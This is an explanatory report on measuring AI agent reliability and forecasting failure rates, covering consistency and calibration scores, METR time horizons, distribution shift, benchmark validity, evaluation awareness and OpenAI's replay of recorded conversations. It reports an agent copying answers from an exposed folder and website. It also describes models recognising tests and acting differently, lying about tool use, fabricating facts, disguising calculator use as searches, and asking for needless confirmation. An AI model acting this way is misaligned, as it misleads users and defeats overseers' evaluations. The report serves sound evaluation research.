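The low consistency scores are easier to interpret as the chance that two runs of the same task will have different outcomes. GPT-5.5 completed 62.8% of GAIA tasks, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, and the agent with that accuracy on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA has an outcome consistency of 0.60. With five runs per task, this score means that two runs will have different outcomes about a quarter of the time. Both will succeed on about 50% of tasks, and at least one will succeed on about 75%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the outcomes will differ only about 11% of the time.

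Smaller models were often as consistent as larger, more capable ones, or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always use the same one. The agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but carry them out in a different order. The varying order may not matter to a user who only wants the right answer, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

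If anything, the consistency scores are too high. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero wherever the developer allowed it, but many customers use a higher setting. Five runs are also too few to reveal all the variation. The erratic agent from the start of this section has a true consistency of 0.64 but would score 0.71 on average in a five-run test.

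The first version of the study had the opposite problem. Its formula gave a task a consistency of zero unless all five runs agreed, so a task with four successes out of five scored no better than one that succeeds half the time. Four readers noticed the error, and the revised version uses (2p − 1)^2, where p is the task's success rate.

Calibration has clearly improved, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination has not. On GAIA, discrimination fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, even as accuracy rose from 46.7% to 79.2%. The newer model's confidence matches its overall success rate more closely, but is less useful for identifying which of its answers are wrong.

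A better Brier score can hide this weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 on τ-bench, but a user who knew its accuracy and assumed an 82% chance of success on every task would have scored 0.85. The model's own ratings were therefore less accurate than a constant guess. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.80, against 0.77 for a constant guess, so its ratings did contain some information. A constant guess also scores higher as accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%, so part of the apparent progress in predictability is progress in capability.

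Rephrased instructions caused more trouble than software faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro's robustness score of 0.86 on GAIA implies that its accuracy fell from 76% to about 66% when users wrote casually. Some of that drop may have occurred because the paraphrases changed the tasks. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of GPT-4o's paraphrases already includes the names France and Paris, which removes a step. Other paraphrases could presumably make a task harder or change its answer, and the published procedure only filters out versions that are too short.

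Most models scored close to 1 for coping with faults, but the test may have been mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments followed that code, only about one injected fault in ten reached the agent as an error, which means roughly 2% of all calls returned one.

Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were financial, such as refunding the wrong amount. Serious violations were rare, but a test of 26 tasks could easily miss them. The judge was GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it assessed, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as a judge raises its own reliability problems.

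They also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they used only one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, so a different one could change the scores considerably. Their revision shows how much the test set-up can matter. The GAIA scaffold had left the correct answers in a folder the agent could open, and in many runs the agent went straight to a website that hosted them. An agent that copies the answer each time will look both accurate and consistent. The team closed both routes before producing the final results.

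### Would better models make these measures unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate reliability measures would be redundant only if models were perfectly accurate. A model that never fails is also perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always claims full confidence. Current models are well short of perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can behave as differently as the erratic and steady agents, and users can put safeguards in the right place only with the steady one.

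Outcome consistency adds less information as accuracy rises, so the objection has some force well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent with average accuracy a can't have a consistency below (2a − 1)^2. At 60% accuracy, this minimum is only 0.04, so measuring consistency adds a lot. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, where measuring consistency adds little. A model that always assigns 100% confidence to its answers and is right 99% of the time will also have excellent calibration and Brier scores.

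Discrimination and robustness don't follow from accuracy in this way. A model that is right 99% of the time may be just as confident in its few errors as in its correct answers, and those errors are what a user most needs to catch. It may also do much worse when someone words the request differently. As models improve, these two measures become more useful relative to outcome consistency. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so we can't tell from the scores how far later models have closed the gap.

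High consistency scores aren't always desirable. A brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest dropping consistency from the average in such cases.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, which measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, shows the gap in another way. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long a human expert needs, not how long the model takes.

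METR times skilled people on most of its more than 100 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

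In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A user who wants the model to succeed four times out of five, rather than half the time, must choose tasks no more than about a fifth as long. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the gap between the two horizons could be larger. This model is the last in METR's log of updates, and METR lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a horizon.

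Compounding errors explain only part of the difference. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, or a little over five hours for a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The measured figure is shorter, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and the model cannot do some fairly short ones at all.

METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. The model had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It behaved partly like the steady agent and partly like the erratic one. The horizon alone would not show this, because even an 80% horizon is an average over tasks. A customer who wants to know whether the model will succeed at a particular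 task again tomorrow still needs repeated runs of that task.

Many customers need a success rate far above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If success follows a logistic curve (a smooth S-shape) in the logarithm of task length, and the curve passes through the two Mythos Preview figures, the 99% horizon would be roughly four minutes. If the 50% horizon were longer and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon even shorter. The four-minute estimate extends the curve far beyond those two figures, so the true value could be several times higher or lower.

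METR has found very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, and expects the same at higher success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that the 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. If the 80% horizon doubles every seven months, it would take about 17 months to grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to 16 hours.

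## Why a passed test may not carry over to real use

Suppose a hospital has tested its discharge-letter model on thousands of letters, repeated the runs and corrected the answer key, so it knows fairly precisely how often the model fails on those letters. The failure rate in daily use could still be very different, because the hospital may write other kinds of letters, retrain the model or have busy doctors type the requests. The test may also have measured something other than what its name suggests, or the model may have behaved differently because the input looked like a test.

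### A different mix of uses

A system's overall failure rate is an average over all kinds of use, weighted by how common each kind is:

r = Σ w_c r_c

Here r_c is the failure rate for uses of kind c, and w_c is that kind's share of all uses. Suppose the model fails on 0.1% of letters based on typed notes and 5% of letters based on scanned handwriting. If 90% of the test letters come from typed notes, the battery measures

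0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

If the hospital's real letters are split evenly between the two, the rate in use is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%

At 500 letters a day, the hospital would expect about three faulty letters but get about thirteen, even though the model is no worse at either kind of letter than it was in the test.

A tester who recorded the two rates separately can correct for this by putting the hospital's own shares into the formula. The precision of the result depends on how well the battery measured the rate for the neglected kind. In a battery of 3,000 letters, only 300 would be handwritten, and 15 failures among them are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 8%. The corrected overall rate could then be from about 1.5% to 4%. If the 3,000 letters were split evenly between the two kinds, the range would narrow to between 2% and 3%. Even if nobody knows the mix in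 advance, the overall rate won't exceed that of the worst kind.

A test may leave out some kinds of use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam's problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

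Image-recognition models that do well on ImageNet, the standard test, can do much worse on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar kinds of object in more varied positions and settings. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) report in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a widely used type of model scored 75.9% on ImageNet but 25.9% on ObjectNet, and that a larger type fell from 86.2% to 52.0%. The comparison is rough because ObjectNet covers only 113 of ImageNet's categories, but a tester who had sorted the images only by type of object would not have predicted such large drops.

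Language models have a similar problem with facts missing from the text. Two patients may type the same question about a painkiller when only one has kidney disease. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the usual corrections for a change in the mix of cases between testing and use cover only differences a model can detect in the text. The paper derives a worst-case bound for the effect of the other differences, but a hospital can't apply separate weights to patients its records don't distinguish.

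### Models that tie on the test but differ in use

D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, mainly studied a less familiar problem called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data like the training data but behave differently on other data. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its examples, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. Changing the seed should make no important difference. To check this, the team trained 50 copies of one image model that differed only in their seeds.

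On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the copies' accuracies typically varied by only 0.11 percentage points around 75.9%. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the variation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as much. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures barely predicted which copies would do best on the pixelated ones.

Two versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera used in training, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. A clinic with the fifth type of camera that chose between them by their test scores would in effect have been choosing at random.

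With underspecification, the training data doesn't favour one copy of a model over another, so which one training produces depends on chance. A flaw in the data is different because every copy learns it. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining it with a new seed would probably produce the same fault, because the marks did predict cancer in the data.

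Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found the effect in a recent speech language model, which combines a language model with a component that processes sound. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower set of data) with six random seeds on 460 hours of clean recordings of people reading aloud. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on similar recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection with more varied speakers. The version with the lowest error rate on the similar recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

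The researchers then expanded their test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. This made the uncertainty from sampling nine times smaller, but the variation between random seeds hardly changed. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced that variation but didn't remove it. The study covers only the fine-tuning stage, for one family of models, in English.

Chance in fine-tuning can affect a model's safety as well as its accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that when a small Llama model was fine-tuned five times on the same data and settings but with different random seeds, its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

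Other evidence is more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 complete training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training went much the same way in most runs, with a few outliers. The largest models had 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the result may not hold for the far larger models now on sale.

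A release battery tests the finished model rather than the procedure that made it. If the tests cover the conditions of use, it doesn't matter that training with a different random seed would have produced a different model. But if the developer trains an updated version, or the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own letters, the new version may match the old one on every familiar test and still differ on handwriting or rare drugs, so the old results for those cases no longer count as evidence about the model in use.

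### People as part of the system

Most benchmarks give the model a complete, carefully worded question. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured what happens when people ask the questions themselves. They used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard benchmark, and recruited 650 people online for their main study. Each participant answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also gave each model every question directly, 50 times.

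On its own, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried to answer the question themselves. A buyer who compared only the models' own scores would have greatly overestimated how much more the better one would help users.

Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy alone and people's accuracy with it was only about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if chance variation were the only thing lowering it. Only 34% of conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the person copying the question almost exactly and submitting the model's answer.

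To find out where the errors came from, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times but that people using it got wrong. In 36% of these conversations, the model gave the right answer and the person ignored it. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. People had often asked a related question instead or left out a number the problem needed. Rabanser and colleagues' paraphrasing test would catch little of this, because it mostly keeps the information in a request.

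People also corrected the models. With Llama, they did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. Among participants who had first answered alone, 54% of wrong answers became right after a chat with a model, and 10% of right answers became wrong. Testing the model by itself can therefore make the whole system look better or worse than it is.

The participants answered exam questions for small payments, using models that are now old. A newer model might prompt the user for the missing number. But someone with a real medical worry may not know which facts matter, and supplying them is then harder than copying a question from the screen.

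Testing with people is slow and expensive, so Chang and colleagues also built a simulated user out of GPT-4o. At first it rarely made the mistakes people make, and the human-AI pairs looked far too accurate. They then fine-tuned it on the real conversations and tested it on questions it hadn't seen. The correlation between its results and those of real people rose from about 0.4 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. The fine-tuned simulator still accounted for only about 40% of the variation between questions.

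*SIM-UT* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India that help patients decide how urgently they need care. Its simulated patients are based on real conversations and were checked by local teams. Testing with them reduced the number of failures that reached real patients but didn't eliminate them, partly because real conversations were longer and more varied than the simulated ones.

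### Tests that measure something other than their name suggests

In Kenya, one chatbot referred a simulated patient with vaginal bleeding for review by a clinician when she should have gone straight to emergency care. The evaluation team scored this as one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss. They agreed on what the chatbot had done but not on whether to count it as a near success or a failure when scoring "safe triage".

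Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, or how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. It matters most for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence in people or harmlessness in a language model. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language conferences. Twenty-nine experts examined how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

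| What the review looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | less than 10% |
| Any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Evidence or argument that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". More than a quarter of the benchmarks drew at least some of their questions from whatever data was easily available. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

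The experts' judgments were not very precise. When two of them examined the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The review also left out tests that companies publish without peer review, which make up much of a modern release battery. Those tests may be better or worse, but they have the same problem. For example, a high score on OpenAI's main safety tests is good evidence that a model follows the company's own policies, but not that those policies prevent harm.

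A valid test can also lose its validity. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally sound, but models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the published ones ended up in training data. Developers can cause a similar effect without copying any questions. *Benchmark Shadows* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments that kept the training settings fixed and varied only the data. Data that resembled a benchmark raised the model's score on it but held back the model's broader development, while more varied data led to better results on new tasks. After training on benchmark-like data, a model's score mostly measures how well the developer prepared it for the benchmark.

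### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested, and this evaluation awareness may change how it behaves, much as a person may work more carefully when an inspector is watching. In an open statement quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in contexts where they believe nobody is watching.

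To measure whether a model can tell a test from real use, researchers mainly ask it, read its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for a trace of the distinction in its internal activity. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), whose team included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, used the first method in *EvalDetectBench*. They assembled 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, showed each one to a model, and asked up to five closed questions, such as whether the conversation served a real need or was meant to assess the model. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

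They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had their company's highest score.

The comparison with real use is needed because models also mistake real conversations for tests. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, six models judged conversations based on real coding sessions and took them for tests about half the time. The choice of transcripts could also change the ranking, because conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes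 that the models answer honestly, which nobody has yet tested.

Counting how often models mention being tested in their written reasoning gives much lower and less stable figures. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% of cases during training. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found them in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The two used different tests, and the figures also depend on what graders count as a remark about being tested. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) includes hedged remarks, such as a comment that a request might be a test. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity differed to some extent between test prompts and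 real ones in all six models it examined.

None of these methods shows whether recognition changes what a model does. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests as tests and never fails those, but fails 1% of the time otherwise. The battery will measure a failure rate of 0.2%. If the model also mistakes half of its real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use will be 0.5%. The calculation is the same as for typed and handwritten letters, but here the battery has too many requests that look like tests. If recognition doesn't change the model's behaviour, both rates will be 1%, even if the model recognises every test.

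To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers have to change a model's awareness that it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Some do this by altering the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that with less awareness, the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave when a test gave it the chance. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tried similar changes on several models, and according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effects varied in size and direction. A model might behave worse in a test, for example, if it concludes that its simulated actions have no consequences.

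Other researchers edit a model's written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that this changed how often a model acted covertly, but Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. The two teams studied different models and behaviours, so both may be right. A model may also still recognise a test after the remark is removed, so small effects don't prove that awareness is harmless. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models often behave more safely when they mention a test, but this correlation can't show which caused the other.

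*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Nayan and colleagues that a model's ability to recognise a test varies independently of its ability to act on that recognition. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Even so, according to the same paper, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

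### What a larger battery can repair

A developer could reasonably reply that these problems call for better tests, and that without tests nobody would know about them. NPR quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, as saying that it is very difficult to make sure that results apply much beyond a test's specific settings. He also thinks that evaluations have given strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that test results are still among the industry's best evidence on safety.

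But running more trials often doesn't make a test better. It can fully correct only a mismatch in the mix of uses, and only if the developer knows the real mix and adds cases of the neglected kinds. Tripling the hospital's battery with the same 90/10 split would leave its headline figure at 0.59%. The other problems make a test measure the wrong quantity, and more trials only measure that quantity more precisely. In the example of the model that recognises 80% of its tests, a million trials would still give the misleading figure of 0.2%.

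To check for underspecification, the developer has to test the system under new conditions, such as other cameras or accents, and repeat those tests for every new version. A test of the whole system has to include people, or simulated users that someone has checked against people. Construct validity depends on the choice of tasks and scoring, and Bean and colleagues argue that a small, well-designed set of questions can be more valid and cheaper to run than a larger one.

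Evaluation awareness is the hardest problem to deal with. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognisable each test is alongside its results. Developers can also make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying recorded conversations, which should give the model fewer cues that it is being tested. The most direct check is to change the model's awareness internally and see whether its behaviour changes. Developers can do this with their own models, but outside evaluators who can only send prompts cannot.

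## Predicting failure rates by replaying real conversations

OpenAI tests new models on recorded conversations between people and a model already in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The new model answers the recorded conversations, and the share of bad answers is used to forecast its failure rate after release. Because the test cases are a random sample of actual use, they contain roughly the right mix of requests and few of the artificial details that help a model recognise a test.

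### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer doesn't yet track.
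4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for a grader (another language model) that looks for each kind. The share of answers the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues write r_c(X → Y) for the rate of misbehaviour c when model X answers conversations recorded with model Y, and r_c(X) for the rate when people actually use X. The forecast assumes that

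r_c(X → Y) ≈ r_c(X)

Predictions from replayed conversations can be wrong if people talk to the new model about different things than they did to the earlier one, or if the test software doesn't behave like the finished product.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed information that could identify users. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or conversations, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concerned dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing the results of a search. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last answer in each conversation.

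The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and scoring rules before looking at the results, so that it couldn't adjust them to fit. It filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The team therefore made its main forecasts without knowing the results, but it finished them after the release, and a developer deciding whether to launch would need them earlier.

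### How well the forecasts did

Each forecast was compared with two simpler ones. The first assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. The second uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI has these prompts for only nine kinds of harmful content. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, from the category-level figures that Williams and colleagues published.

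| Misbehaviour (rate per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

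The simulation's clearest success was its forecast for lying about tools. The rate of this behavior more than tripled between the two models, which a developer who assumed no change would have missed. Its worst failure was its forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become rare, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

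OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the whole study. But five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, so a developer relying on them would have thought the model safer than it was.

In the most widely quoted result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, against 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. The 13 cases come from three releases, and only four belong to the blind forecast for GPT-5.4. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed a single prompt. A tester could avoid such ties with a harder or larger set of prompts.

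A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by 1.5 times. Over all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance. That may not matter much, since a small change is less likely to affect a release decision.

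Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

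The preregistered test compared the forecasts more strictly. If a grader finds K failures among N answers, a forecast p receives the penalty

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

which is lowest when p equals the observed rate. The simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three. The study therefore gives no evidence on this measure that replaying hundreds of thousands of conversations is better than assuming that nothing changes.

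The score doesn't show that the no-change forecast is better either, because a few common misbehaviours dominate it. When the true rate q is small, a forecast of p has a penalty about q ln(q/p) − q + p above the lowest possible. This excess is about 104 per 100,000 for fabricated facts, where the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, but only about 73 per 100,000 for calculator hacking, where the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the lower average penalty.

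The largest correction to the study also involved fabricated facts. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. Correcting the mistake raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The team also fixed an error that had weakened the difficult prompts. After that fix, the simulation still had the lower penalty for six of nine kinds of harmful content, with a p-value of 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The simulation's forecasts from before the release didn't clearly beat either alternative.

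Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation is most useful when failure rates change substantially. Its predictions were closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of 9 cases where they changed less. This difference is partly built into the comparison, because the no-change forecast is necessarily less accurate when rates change more. Still, developers most need advance warning of large changes, which the no-change forecast can never predict.

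The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found that its automated audit would have caught it before release. But this is only one behaviour, which was fairly common and already known to the team. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The team calculated that this rules out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000 answers, provided that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times. At that rate, a behaviour would occur about 20 times in the sample on average, so it would be very unlikely to occur fewer than ten times.

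### Where the errors came from

After GPT-5.4's release, the team could split each error into two parts by having the model answer conversations that people had really had with it:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using old conversations instead of new ones. The second measures the effect of the test environment, because the model and the conversations are the same as in real use. These effects can partly cancel. If the environment halves the rate and the old conversations raise it by half, the forecast is only 25% too low.

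The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the 21-fold miss. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT users, and they have since fixed this. This is encouraging because a developer has more control over its test software than over what users will ask, but only another blind forecast can show whether the fix worked.

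The conversations were a smaller problem, although usage varies a good deal. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, rates changed more from week to week while the same model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made, for example to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The team sampled from a long period to get more varied conversations, but now thinks the most recent ones would probably have given better forecasts.

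### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to other software, and each result depends on the agent's earlier actions and on files and servers that have since changed. Running an untested model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

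- the original record, so that a repeated call could get the same response as before, including any error message;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands that didn't need a network;
- a database of real tool calls and their responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To check how realistic the results were, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, that rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might notice differences that this judge missed.

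When GPT-5.4 repeated its own recorded tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. OpenAI then used the method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories when used inside the company. Williams and colleagues don't compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so the agent experiment shows that the simulation is realistic but doesn't yet show that it predicts well.

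Unrealistic tools can also make replayed conversations easier to recognize as tests, which would undo one of the method's main advantages. When asked whether ordinary chat conversations came from a test or from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the cases in every conventional evaluation. OpenAI's later post *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that an environment is artificial. Later models may also recognize a simulation that GPT-5.4 took for real use.

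### What replayed conversations leave out

The simulation can measure only failures that occur in the conversations it replays. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. If a run of 200,000 messages produced no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100,000, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a million replays.

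Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a disproportionate number of risky conversations, then correcting for their true share of use. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and only in the riskiest 1%. The failure rate within that group is then one in 100,000, so a million replays from it should produce about ten failures. Multiplying the measured rate by 1% gives the overall rate. But this works only if the developer has correctly identified which conversations are risky.

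Replaying more conversations doesn't help with new uses. If a new model can operate a bank account and the old one couldn't, no recorded conversation contains the requests people will make once that's possible. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such jumps in what a model can do. Even replays of familiar requests are slightly artificial, because the earlier answers in each conversation came from the old model. The user might have said something different in response to the new model's answers.

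The study also excluded a large part of OpenAI's business. It covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, company accounts, conversations with attached files and anything sent through the API, which other companies use to build products. The hospital from the earlier sections would probably fall into several of the excluded groups, especially if it uploads scanned notes. It could instead replay its own past letters with a new model to forecast how often the model would fail on its own patients and handwriting.

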